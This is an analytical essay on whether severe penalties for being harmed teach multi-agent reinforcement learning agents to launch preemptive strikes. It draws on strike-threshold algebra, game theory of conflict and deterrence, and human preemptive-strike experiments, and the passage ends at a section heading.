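# Do Severe Penalties for Being Harmed Teach Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Agents to Strike First?

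## What a harm penalty is and what striking first means

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several software agents by trial and error in a shared environment. In many such environments, especially combat games, the agents can hurt one another, and designers often subtract reward from an agent when another agent attacks, eliminates or exploits it. The amount subtracted is the agent's harm penalty, L.

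Two agents gather apples on a small grid, and each has a beam that can knock the other out of play for a while. Before either has fired, one turns until its beam points at the other. It may be about to fire, or it may be turning towards an apple. The agent in the line of fire faces an ambiguous co-player, meaning another agent whose observed behaviour fits both hostile and harmless intentions. It can fire first, step aside, or go on picking apples. If the designer raises the penalty for being hit from 1 point to 100, will training produce an agent that fires first more often, including at partners that were only reaching for an apple?

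### How the agents learn

An agent in reinforcement learning follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every observation. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over time. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, the default in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

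Their agents use Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in situation s, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A harm penalty changes the estimates through r. If an agent keeps picking apples in front of a raised beam and the beam hits it, r falls by L, which lowers the estimate for "keep picking" in that situation. The estimates for "fire" and "step aside" do not change, so after enough such encounters one of them may become the highest, but the rule itself does not favour firing over stepping aside.

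An agent that always chose the action with the highest estimate would never learn how good the others are, so during training it sometimes acts at random, which is called exploration. Leibo and colleagues' agents always acted at random at the start of training and one time in ten at the end. One of their eight actions was firing a beam, so early on each agent fired on about one step in eight. Agents therefore take accidental hits before any of them has learnt a hostile policy. If being hit carried an explicit fine, these accidents would already lower an agent's estimate for standing in front of a partner.

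These agents are also independent learners, meaning that each learns from its own reward and treats the other agent as part of the environment, without reasoning about what that agent has learnt or is about to do. For such a learner, ambiguity means only that the same observation is sometimes followed by a hit and sometimes by nothing.

Many projects instead use self-play, where an agent trains against copies of its own policy. In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for instance, one agent learns while the others keep fixed policies, and after each episode all of them receive its new policy. Self-play could matter a good deal here because any habit of striking first is copied to the partners, which makes them more dangerous and gives the next round of training more hits to learn from.

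### Why designers penalise harm

Adding extra rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), on an agent for the shooting game Doom, gives the usual reason for it. The official score is kills minus suicides. An agent rewarded on that score alone collects experience in which almost every step earns zero, and the rare reward arrives long after the actions that produced it. The designers therefore added small rewards for picking up items and small penalties for losing health. (They also penalised shooting, which pushes the other way from anything that might encourage a first strike.)

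Death is even rarer than injury, often happening at most once per episode, and a large penalty lets it weigh against thousands of ordinary steps. The prey in the flocking project earn 1 point per step and lose 1,000 when the predator catches them. But a penalty is only large relative to the other rewards. In the team battle of *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent loses 1 point for dying and earns 80 to 100 for a kill, so the harm penalty can hardly matter. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) reports that the size of the penalty in a sports game had "a huge effect on the resulting behaviours". However, that penalty was not for injury, since each team lost reward whenever the other gained some.

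Designers also want agents that perform well alongside agents they did not train with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a test suite that places trained agents among unfamiliar ones. In one scenario, an aggressor joins eight residents who have divided up a territory. Residents that can still defend themselves do much better than residents that share the land just as well but have lost that skill. A designer preparing agents for such a test has a fair reason to penalize losses to an attacker heavily.

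A harm penalty can be explicit, a negative reward for being hit, or implicit, reward that the victim forgoes. Gathering, the apple game that Leibo and colleagues built, has only the implicit kind. Two hits with the beam "tag" a player and remove it for a set number of steps. Tagging doesn't directly change either player's reward, but the victim misses the chance to collect apples. This matters when interpreting experiments because a longer removal increases the victim's loss and also gives the attacker more time alone with the apples. It therefore strengthens both the motive to defend and the motive to rob. An explicit penalty can increase the victim's loss without giving the attacker any benefit.

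### Preemptive strikes and other attacks

A preemptive strike is an attack that an agent makes first, to avoid being attacked. *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* defines preemptive behaviour in people in much the same way, as a costly action that harms another party to remove or disable a potential threat. A predatory strike is an attack made to gain something, such as sole access to a resource. If the other agent has already attacked, a strike against it is retaliation. Withdrawal means moving out of range, which deals with the threat without an attack.

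*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) contains a good example of predation. In its Survivor game, agents eat food, lose 1 point for dying and lose 0.1 for attacking another agent alone, but earn 1 for attacking as a group. When there are 225 agents on the map, they gather food and leave one another alone, but when there are 630, those near the food rush to it while those further away team up and kill. Because group attacks are rewarded, the killings are poor evidence about the effect of the penalty for dying.

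Preemptive and predatory strikes can look identical, and a Q-learner can't be asked why it struck, but changing the game can distinguish them. Removing the partner's beam should stop preemptive strikes, since there is nothing left to prevent, while predatory strikes should stop if the contested apples are removed.

### Fear and greed

Game theory expresses the two motives as differences between payoffs. Two players each choose to cooperate (here, to hold back) or to defect (to attack). R is the payoff to each when both hold back, T the payoff for attacking a player who holds back, S the payoff for holding back while the other attacks, and P the payoff to each when both attack. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R (which they call greed) and P > S (which they call fear) holds. The size of greed is T − R and the size of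 fear is P − S, and neither name implies anything about an agent's inner state.

Their paper prints three standard games. In each cell the payoff to player A comes first.

| Game | Both hold back | A holds back, B attacks | A attacks, B holds back | Both attack | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 |
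| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The relevant game is the stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Attacking a partner who holds back earns a reward of 3, while holding back as well earns 4, so an agent sure of its partner has no reason to attack, but distrust alone can lead it to do so. Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, a thesis that applies Thomas Hobbes's philosophy to learning agents, finds the same logic in Hobbes, who argues that people of roughly equal strength cannot be sure of one another, so each concludes that the safe course is to invade first.

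### Three predictions

Judging by the payoffs, a harm penalty should produce attacks. If it falls only on an agent that held back while its partner attacked, it lowers S and leaves R, T and P unchanged, so fear grows by the size of the penalty, L. In the stag hunt above, a penalty of 2 raises fear from 1 to 3. In chicken, the same penalty lowers S from 1 to −1 and raises fear from −1 to 1, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Whether striking first gives the higher expected payoff also depends on how likely the partner is to attack. The strike threshold, q*, is the probability of attack at which striking first becomes the better choice.

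Agents cannot leave a two-by-two game, but in most simulated worlds they can retreat, and they may learn to do that instead of striking first. Designers of combat games have complained of this. Lee, Oh and Lee (2026), in *TABX*, a battle simulator for training teams of agents, give the losing side −1 at the end of an episode and remark that this often makes agents avoid combat. To discourage stalling, they declare the learning team the loser if a battle times out with the sides level. Their remark is based on design experience, without a comparison of penalty sizes, and the penalty is for losing the battle, not for each injury. The reward in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) includes −1 for an agent's own death and −2 for the loss of its squad. It also includes a retreat term, which at its original strength could cancel the reward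 for staying close to the enemy, and in some episodes both sides backed away without a fight. The designers halved the coefficients. Because the retreat term caused the problem, the case shows how easily agents settle on withdrawal but provides little evidence about the effect of the death penalty.

One agent's avoidance can also let another act boldly. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) had two agents cross a grid with a large penalty for colliding. Although their positions were symmetric, one agent learned to go straight to its goal and the other learned to wait or step around it. Whichever agent happened to find the goal first took the aggressive role. A collision ends the episode for both agents, so with the penalty both do badly if neither yields, as in the game of chicken. Neither agent can disable the other in advance.

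The penalty may also have no effect. Suppose the agent has the same chance p of being hit whether it attacks, retreats or carries on, perhaps because its shot does not disable the partner or because other enemies are nearby. Then the penalty lowers the expected return of every action by p × L, and their ranking stays the same. Payoffs from predation can also be so large that L makes no visible difference, as would be expected when a kill earns 80 points and a death subtracts 1.

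### What an experiment has to measure

Testing these predictions requires measuring the rate of first strikes against harmless partners, per encounter, at several values of L with everything else fixed. Total attacks are not enough. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression in Gathering as the rate of beam use while both players were in play, which is reasonable for their purpose but combines first strikes with return fire, predatory attacks and misses. The partners should be scripted or frozen policies that carry a working beam, approach and turn as an attacker might, and never fire. The experiment should also record how far agents stay from their partners, because otherwise a penalty that teaches avoidance would seem to have no effect.

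Psychologists have isolated fear as a motive for attack by using a control in which the partner cannot strike. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) describes a preemptive strike game in which two people each hold 1,000 yen and have 30 seconds to press a button. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 500 yen and can no longer strike back. A player whose partner holds back keeps 900 yen by attacking and 1,000 by also holding back, so greed is negative. If both press and each is equally likely to be faster, they average 700 yen each, while a player who holds back and is attacked keeps 500. Fear is therefore 200 yen, and the game is a stag hunt. In an earlier experiment with the same design, almost half the participants attacked when both could press, but only 1 of 26 did when the partner had no working button.

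The stakes in that earlier work were higher, with a loss of 1,000 yen out of 1,500, and the same calculation gives a fear value of 450. Attack rates were 50% and 30% in its two studies, compared with 19% in the later one. That fits the attack prediction for people, but the endowment changed along with the damage, and Mifune and colleagues call for an experiment that varies only the damage. Their participants also read the rules and decided once. A learning agent has to discover the rules through its rewards, so the control has to be applied during training, with one population learning with partners that can fire and another with partners that cannot. Disarming the partner only at test time would mostly show whether behavior learned with armed partners carries over.

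No known experiment with learning agents varies the harm penalty alone and counts first strikes against harmless partners, so the evidence is indirect. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) comes close, and its results changed with the rewards and the rule for ending episodes. It trained pairs of agents that earned 1 point for each step they stayed alive. When this was the only reward and episodes ran until both agents had died, the agents did not seek each other out but almost always attacked an opponent within reach. When dead agents received −1 and the episode ended as soon as one agent remained, they learned not to attack an opponent within reach. With 100 points for a kill and −100 for a death, kills rose slowly but stayed close to zero.

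The ending rule changed at the same time as the penalty, so the penalty may not be the cause of the truce. Under the new rule, killing the opponent also stops the survivor's own income, which may be enough to explain the truce. It is also unclear why agents attacked when there was no explicit penalty. Death still meant forgone reward, so the attacks may have been preemptive, or the agents may have swung at whatever was near because doing so didn't lower their reward. A run with an opponent unable to attack would have helped to separate the two explanations. Fanti recorded kills per episode and judged the rest by watching the trained agents, so there is no count of who struck first.

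## When a larger penalty makes striking first pay

An agent that is unsure whether its co-player will attack can strike a harmless partner and lose any reward restraint would have earned, or hold back against an attacker and be harmed. Which mistake loses more reward on average depends on q, the probability that the other agent will attack. A harm penalty can increase both losses. The derivation below uses only expected rewards, not experimental results. It identifies the action with the highest expected reward, which training may not find.

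### The strike threshold

Holding back earns R if the partner is harmless and S if it attacks. Striking earns T or P in the same two cases. Striking therefore pays better on average when

(1 − q)T + qP > (1 − q)R + qS

Collecting terms gives q(P − S) > (1 − q)(R − T). The left side is fear times the chance of an attack. The right side is the reward that the agent gives up by striking a harmless partner, times the chance that the partner is harmless. If both differences are positive, as in the stag hunt, the two sides balance at the strike threshold:

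q* = (R − T) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

In the stag hunt tabulated earlier, both differences are 1, so q* is 0.5. A penalty of 2 that falls only on an agent attacked while holding back lowers q* to 0.25. A penalty of 20 lowers it to below 0.05, so striking would have the higher expected reward even against a partner that attacks only once in 20 times.

The formula doesn't apply to every game. In chicken, both differences are negative, which reverses the inequality, so striking pays only when the partner is unlikely to attack. In the prisoner's dilemma, striking pays at any q, so there is no threshold for a penalty to lower.

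### Where the penalty lands

Most environments don't confine the penalty to agents that held back. An agent that fires at an attacker may take a hit anyway, and a harmless partner may return fire. Let h0 be the chance of harm for an agent that holds back against an attacker, h1 the chance if it strikes the attacker, and r the chance that a harmless partner hits back after a strike. Let t be what the agent gains from striking a harmless partner, before any penalty, and set the other payoffs to zero. The expected rewards are then:

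| | Partner is harmless | Partner attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | R | −h0L |
| Strike | t − rL | −h1L |

Putting these into the threshold formula gives

q* = (R − t + Lr) / [R − t + Lr + L(h0 − h1)]

The averted harm, h0 − h1, is how much striking an attacker lowers the agent's chance of being hit. Suppose that it is 0.5, as when striking first cuts that chance from 75% to 25%, and that striking a harmless partner lowers the agent's payoff by 2 points (R − t = 2).

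| Penalty L | q* if harmless partners never hit back (r = 0) | q* if they hit back a quarter of the time (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| No upper limit | 0 | 0.33 |

With r = 0, a penalty of 200 makes it worth striking almost anyone. With r = 0.25, raising the penalty from 20 to 200 makes little difference, because agents that attack harmless partners now risk the penalty too. For very large L, the 2 points become negligible and q* approaches r / (r + h0 − h1), which depends on neither the apples nor the penalty. At least in theory, then, a modest chance of return fire greatly limits the effect of a huge penalty.

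If h0 = h1, as with a beam that doesn't disable its target, q* is 1 and no penalty makes striking first worthwhile. So the size of the penalty is a poor guide to whether striking first is worthwhile unless we also estimate how much a first strike protects the agent.

All this assumes that striking a harmless partner costs the agent something. If it gains 2 points instead (t − R = 2), as it might when apples are scarce, and r stays at 0.25, then at L = 2 the agent should strike at any q, for the loot alone. At L = 8 the expected cost of return fire cancels the gain. Above that, the agent should strike only when q exceeds a threshold, which rises to about 0.23 at L = 20 and 0.32 at L = 200. A larger penalty therefore makes a predatory agent less ready to strike, though it makes a peaceful one readier, and both thresholds end up near one third. An experiment that counted only total attacks could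 find either effect, depending on how much its agents stood to gain or lose by striking a harmless partner.

### When the agent can retreat

Suppose the agent can also leave, which earns 1 point whatever the partner does. Take R = 3, t = 1, h0 = 0.75, h1 = 0.25 and r = 0.25, with a partner that is an attacker half the time. The agent's overall chance of harm is then 37.5% if it holds back and 25% if it strikes. The danger of leaving depends on the map, so the table compares an easy escape, where an attacker hits 10% of the agents that leave, with an exposed one, where it hits 60%. Each entry is an expected reward.

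| Penalty L | Hold back | Strike | Retreat, easy escape | Retreat, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| 20 | −6 | −4.5 | 0 | −5 |
| 200 | −73.5 | −49.5 | −9 | −59 |

When escape is easy, retreat is the best choice at every penalty in the table. On the exposed map, holding back is best up to a penalty of about 6.7, retreat is best from there to 10, and striking is best above 10. A designer who tried penalties of 2 and 8 on that map could reasonably conclude that harm penalties teach avoidance, then raise the penalty to 20 and find that agents strike first.

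Once L is large enough, the best action is the one with the lowest chance of harm, and every other reward only breaks ties. That action will often be retreat. But a one-step calculation may somewhat overstate how safe retreat is, because the partner can follow a retreating agent, whereas a disabled partner can't for a time. Over a long episode, a strike may prevent more harm than h0 − h1 measures at the first encounter.

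### When both sides are doing the same sum

So far q has been fixed. But the partner may carry the same penalty, and then a penalty that makes one agent readier to strike also makes the other more dangerous. In Thomas Schelling's 1960 example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other suspects that he will.

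Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, model this with two armed groups that each choose peace or attack in every period. If both choose peace, each receives π and the game continues. Lasting peace is therefore worth π/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. The game ends as soon as either group attacks. A surprise attacker gets F, its victim gets S, and each gets W if they attack together, with F > W > S. In the earlier notation, π/(1 − δ) is R, F is T, W is P, and S is unchanged. W − S, which they call the preemptive incentive, is fear.

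When both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last if F is no greater than π/(1 − δ). The victim's payoff S doesn't affect this condition, because nobody suffers a surprise attack in a peaceful equilibrium. By this reasoning, a penalty that fell only on victims of surprise attacks would not make peace harder to sustain.

The result changes when each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. Take two equally strong groups, each of which keeps the peace if its estimate is above some cut-off. A group whose estimate sits right at the cut-off knows that the other's is about as likely to be below it as above, so it faces something like a 50% chance of attack, however small the errors are. For peace to survive there, holding back has to be the better choice against a coin flip:

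π/(1 − δ) − F > W − S

In other words, q* must be above one half. Game theorists call the outcome that passes this test the risk-dominant equilibrium. When mutual attack passes it instead, immediate conflict is the only equilibrium that survives small errors. (Attacking always remains an equilibrium in this model, so passing the test means that peace is possible, not that it will happen.)

In the worked example with R − t = 2 and an averted harm of 0.5, peace fails the test once the penalty exceeds 4 if harmless partners never hit back, or 8 if they hit back a quarter of the time. If r is at least as large as the averted harm, q* never falls below one half and peace passes at any penalty. These cut-offs come from applying Chassang and Padró i Miquel's condition, which they developed with weapons in mind, to the penalty formula.

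Weapons are a useful comparison because they lower all three conflict payoffs. Adding weapons makes a surprise attack less rewarding, which favours peace, but also makes it worse to be caught unprepared, which works against peace. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that for equal groups, arming both sides helps peace only if S falls by less than the combined fall in F and W. Their explanation depends on how destruction grows with the stock of weapons. Surprise makes the attacker's arsenal more effective and the victim's less so. In an example with invented numbers, surprise doubles the attacker's effective arsenal and halves the victim's, and an arsenal does almost no damage below an effective size of 1 and 10 points of damage above it.

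| Weapons on each side | Damage to victim of surprise | Damage to each in a simultaneous attack | Damage to surprise attacker | Change in how much peace must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

At a weapons level of 0.7, only a surprise attack is devastating, so striking first matters enormously and peace is hardest to keep. At 3, even a crippled victim can do full damage, and peace is easier to keep than with hardly any weapons. They use this to reconcile the belief that nuclear weapons kept the Cold War from becoming open war with the belief that semi-automatic rifles fuel civil wars in Africa. These beliefs motivate the model but are not tests of it. The journal version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), keeps the conclusion that adding weapons can first make peace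 harder to keep and then make it easier.

For unequal groups, peace requires the product of the two sides' margins in favour of peace to exceed the product of their preemptive incentives. Penalising only one of two agents can therefore make peace fail, even though the other agent's rewards haven't changed, because the penalised agent now has more reason to strike first. Inequality in strength can also help peace. If one group is overwhelmingly stronger, neither gains much by moving first, and peace may hold where equals would fight, provided the weaker group can still inflict serious losses on an attacker.

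They also consider peacekeepers who arrive late. When both groups know the payoffs exactly, the promise of late intervention encourages attacks because it spares the attacker the worst of a long war. When both groups are uncertain about the payoffs, the promise also reduces the harm a victim suffers from a surprise attack, which gives each group less reason to strike early. The second effect can outweigh the first, most clearly when a victim's position would otherwise keep worsening relative to the attacker's. If victims can recover and retaliate, late intervention may do more harm than good.

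It is uncertain how far this applies to learning agents. The model's groups know each other's strategies and reason about them, which independent learners do not do, and neither group can leave. The model still shows why it is useful to track how a penalty changes the payoff for being caught unprepared relative to the payoffs for attacking.

### Shared costs and deterrence

The usual objection to this argument is that severe harm deters everyone from striking, but that deterrence depends on the certainty of retaliation. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) describes the Cold War version, mutually assured destruction, in which each side keeps enough weapons to hit back after a first strike. In the notation above, retaliation against an unprovoked strike is nearly certain (r is close to 1) and striking first averts almost nothing (h1 is close to h0), so the threshold q*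 is close to 1 at any penalty. Without that certainty of retaliation, a large L does not remove the burglar's and the householder's incentive to strike first.

In their experiment, pairs of participants earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery in each of 12 rounds and could buy one rocket per round for AU$1. They could also pay AU$1.50 to strike the other player. A strike deactivated both players if they had equal numbers of rockets, and otherwise only the player with fewer. A deactivated player lost all previous lottery earnings, kept only 10% of later ones, and could no longer strike. In one treatment, one player started half a rocket ahead, so the numbers could never be equal. The player with more rockets could then strike safely, and the strike rate rose dramatically even though the loss from deactivation was unchanged.

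The averted-harm argument would predict this, but the head start also changed other things. A player who was ahead could also strike for gain, to save the cost of staying ahead. In another treatment, players could not see each other's stocks, and they struck much less often even though they bought about as many rockets. Not knowing whether a strike would backfire seems to have been enough to discourage it.

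In an earlier game, described in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), no balance of weapons deterred a first strike. A strike cost victims all their earnings and left them unable to strike back. Striking brought no material gain, yet as many as 80% of participants struck, according to Abbink and colleagues. Abbink and de Haan ran treatments to separate spite from the fear of other people's spite. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and found that mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably.

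High shared costs can also cause conflict by making a player expect the other to back down. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two players who divide a territory, either of whom can seize a larger share. If only one does, the other chooses between conceding and fighting. A higher cost of conflict makes the other player more willing to concede, so seizing becomes more attractive, and sometimes both players seize at once. Raising the cost can therefore raise the probability of conflict up to a point, and lower it after that. When costs are high, the game is like chicken, and players are aggressive because they are confident the other will concede. It can be like a stag hunt, with players attacking out of distrust, if costs are low and the first mover has a large advantage.

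This seems to contradict the threshold formula, in which a high penalty produces distrust. The difference is whether the victim gets a chance to yield. Baliga and Sjöström note that their result assumes it does, and that if players instead feared surprise attacks that led straight to conflict, high costs combined with a large first-mover advantage could produce the stag-hunt pattern. Their result applies to an agent that can see a partner approaching and step aside. It roughly matches the behavior of the agents that crossed a grid under a heavy collision penalty, where one learned to go straight and the other to give way. An agent in the path of a raised beam may not have a chance to yield.

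### Preemptive strikes by people

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed the preemptive strike game described earlier, in which the first player to press a button disarms the other. Pressing always costs money, so material gain can't be the motive. Spite could be, but it can't explain many of the attacks, because almost nobody pressed when the partner was unarmed.

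Several later experiments used the same rules with different stakes, so q* can be calculated for each. The thresholds below assume that players care only about average earnings and that, if both press, each is equally likely to be first. A risk-averse player's threshold would be lower.

| Experiment | If neither presses, each keeps | First to press keeps | The other keeps | Share of stake the victim loses | q* | Attack rate |
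|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, 2013 | ¥1,500 | ¥1,400 | ¥500 | 67% | 0.18 | 50% and 30% (two studies) |
| Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, one against one | ¥500 | ¥400 | ¥100 | 80% | 0.40 | about 40% |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2017 | ¥1,000 | ¥900 | ¥500 | 50% | 0.33 | 19% |
| Halevy, as reported by Chipman (2017), in *The Value of Hope*, control group | $3.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 83% | 0.33 | 50% |

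Attack rates don't follow the threshold. If people followed it, attacks would be most common where q* is lowest, but the game with the highest threshold, 0.40, has about twice the attack rate of the 2017 game. The rates fit somewhat better with the share of the stake that the victim loses. With the two 2013 studies pooled at about 34%, the rates are 19%, 34%, 40% and 50% as that share rises from half to five sixths. This pattern suggests that the share matters, but four experiments with different participants and procedures can't establish that. In 2016, for instance, players first rehearsed winning and losing and then had five minutes to think.

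Nearly all of the drop in attacks between 2013 and 2017 came from women. In the second of the 2013 studies, 32% of men and 29% of women attacked. In 2017, 30% of men and only 5% of women did. Mifune and colleagues, who had not expected this, suggest that women may be more sensitive both to the danger of exploitation and to the wrongness of harming someone for a trivial reason, so that a smaller danger left the moral objection stronger.

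The evidence for the motive is better. After the 2017 game, participants rated from 1 to 7 how worried they had been that their partner would press first. Attackers averaged 5.5 and the others 3.7. Of the 34 attackers, 17 said they would have been happier with mutual restraint, and only 5 preferred a successful attack. Participants answered after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice, but their answers agree with the results of the 2013 control condition.

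The payoffs do not explain how groups behaved. Mifune and colleagues in 2016 also had teams of three play against individuals and against other teams, with the same stakes for each person. The attack rate roughly doubled when a team faced one person and was about the same in every other condition. The researchers had expected more attacks against teams, since people tend to regard groups as aggressive. One possible reason for the result is that a single opponent could cost the team a total of ¥1,200, while the team could cost that opponent only ¥400. Another is that the team overestimated how frightened the individual would be. Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, found that a threat from another group aroused intense fear and hope but didn't change how often people struck. People did tend to strike first in versions where the groups had punishment or leaders.

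Fear as an emotion may matter less than fear as a difference between payoffs. Halevy, a Stanford professor of organisational behaviour, induced different emotions in participants before the game. According to Chipman, 49% of frightened participants attacked, compared with 50% of the control group and only 31% of hopeful participants. The payoffs made striking attractive, and inducing fear did not add to that. The payoffs are also what matter for reinforcement learning, since an agent has no emotions for a designer to change.

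These games don't let players leave, so they can't show whether people would rather withdraw. *Fight or flight?*, a conference abstract on people who defend their group, says they are willing to join in because leaving would harm them economically and socially. That fits the table for the exposed map, where fighting is worthwhile when escape is poor, but the abstract concerns defence against hostile outsiders, not first strikes on ambiguous ones.

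In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the design, Simunovic calls staying passive the choice that maximises benefit, which is true if the partner also stays passive. Against participants in the first 2013 study, half of whom attacked, holding back earned ¥1,000 on average and attacking earned about ¥1,175. Against those in the second study, 30% of whom attacked, attacking still earned slightly more, ¥1,265 compared with ¥1,200. In 2017, when 19% attacked and the loss was smaller, holding back earned more, about ¥904 compared with ¥861. A simple learner that played many rounds against the first group would have found that attacking earns more, while one that played against the 2017 group would have found that holding back does. If the learner's partners were also learning, either habit would tend to reinforce itself.

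## Learning experiments in two-player matrix games

In a stag hunt, two agents that both hold back have no reason to change, however large the penalty for being attacked. But learning agents start by acting more or less at random, so an agent that holds back sometimes incurs the penalty. Matrix games, in which each agent makes a single choice and a table gives the payoffs, are the simplest setting for testing whether agents that start this way both learn to hold back.

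### One learning step with an unreliable partner

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, whereas Q-learning adjusts estimates of their value. Suppose an agent hunts stag (holds back) with probability x, and its partner does so with probability y. The agent's expected reward is

U = x[yR + (1 − y)S] + (1 − x)[yT + (1 − y)P]

A policy-gradient step moves x in the direction that raises U, by an amount proportional to the slope:

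dU/dx = y(R − T) − (1 − y)(P − S)

The sign of the slope depends on the same comparison as the strike threshold, with q = 1 − y.

Now suppose the partner prefers stag but picks an action at random one time in five, so it hunts hare 10% of the time. The payoffs R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1 stay as in the stag hunt tabulated earlier, and only S falls. The agent starts at x = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.01.

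| S | 0.9 × (R − T) | 0.1 × (P − S) | Slope | x after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 | 0.508 |
| −5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.503 |
| −20 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −1.2 | 0.488 |
| −100 | 0.9 | 10.1 | −9.2 | 0.408 |

The sign changes at S = −8. Below that, the agent learns to hunt hare even though its partner hunts hare only by accident. If the partner is also learning, it then faces an agent that hunts stag less often, which pushes the partner toward hare too.

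With a perfectly reliable partner (y = 1), the slope is +1 at any S, but exploration can make a partner unreliable. In a two-action game, an agent that acts at random 10% of the time hunts hare at least 5% of the time, which exceeds the threshold q* of 4.5% at S = −20. Two agents that had already reached mutual restraint would therefore drift away from it during training, although neither would have a reason to leave once exploration stopped.

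The size of the possible loss relative to what cooperation adds pushes learners towards hare. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, write that mutual hare is risk-dominant because hunting hare always has the better worst case, but that isn't quite enough. In one of their own games, with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1, the two terms of the slope cancel exactly against a partner that chooses by coin flip.

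### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied this problem with Q-learners in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. In their penalty game, two agents always receive the same reward, and the penalty k is zero or negative.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 | Average against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 10 | 0 | k | (10 + k)/3 |
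| Play 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Play 3 | k | 0 | 10 | (10 + k)/3 |

The agents do best if both play action 1 or both play action 3. But if k is −100, actions 1 and 3 each average −30 while the partner is still choosing at random, so both agents turn to action 2. They stay there because neither gains by switching unless the other does too. At k = −8, all three actions have the same average.

Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty k from 0 to −100 and averaged results over 100 trials. The chance of reaching one of the best outcomes fell as the penalty grew, and at −100 they describe convergence to the 2-point outcome as virtually assured. At −10, only a little past the break-even value, ordinary learners sometimes settled on a 10-point outcome and sometimes on the 2-point one.

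The agents in the penalty sweep were joint-action learners, which store a value for every pair of actions and count how often the partner has chosen each of its actions. Such an agent can have learned that a matching pair yields 10 and still avoid it, because it weights that 10 by how often its partner has played the matching action so far. Claus and Boutilier found the same general pattern for independent learners. So ignorance of the payoffs doesn't cause this avoidance, and showing agents the payoff table would not by itself remove it.

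Later work turned the game into a benchmark. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) repeats it for 25 rounds with k set to 0, −25, −50, −75 and −100. A perfect score is 250, and a pair of agents stuck on action 2 earns 50. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) gives scores for four learning methods at the same penalties. All four earned 250 at k = 0. At every penalty from −25 to −100, one method still earned 250 and the other three earned 50, so the failure depends on the learning method as well as on the payoffs. A designer who tested those three methods only at penalties of 25 and 100 would have concluded that the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

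Claus and Boutilier's climbing game suggests why the agents don't find a way out later. Its best outcome gives each agent 11, but if one agent switches to its action from the second-best outcome, both lose 30. Their learners first settled on a pair of actions worth 5. One agent then switched actions, which raised this to 6, and the other responded with a switch that raised it to 7, where they stayed. Each improvement needed only one agent to switch, but getting from 7 to 11 needs both to switch at once, and the chance of this becomes very small as exploration declines. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test and reports that many algorithms get stuck at safer outcomes.

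In both games, the agents share every reward, including the penalty for failing to match actions, and neither agent can attack the other. The results are relevant because an agent penalized for being hit also averages its rewards over the actions of an exploring partner.

### Lowering only the victim's payoff

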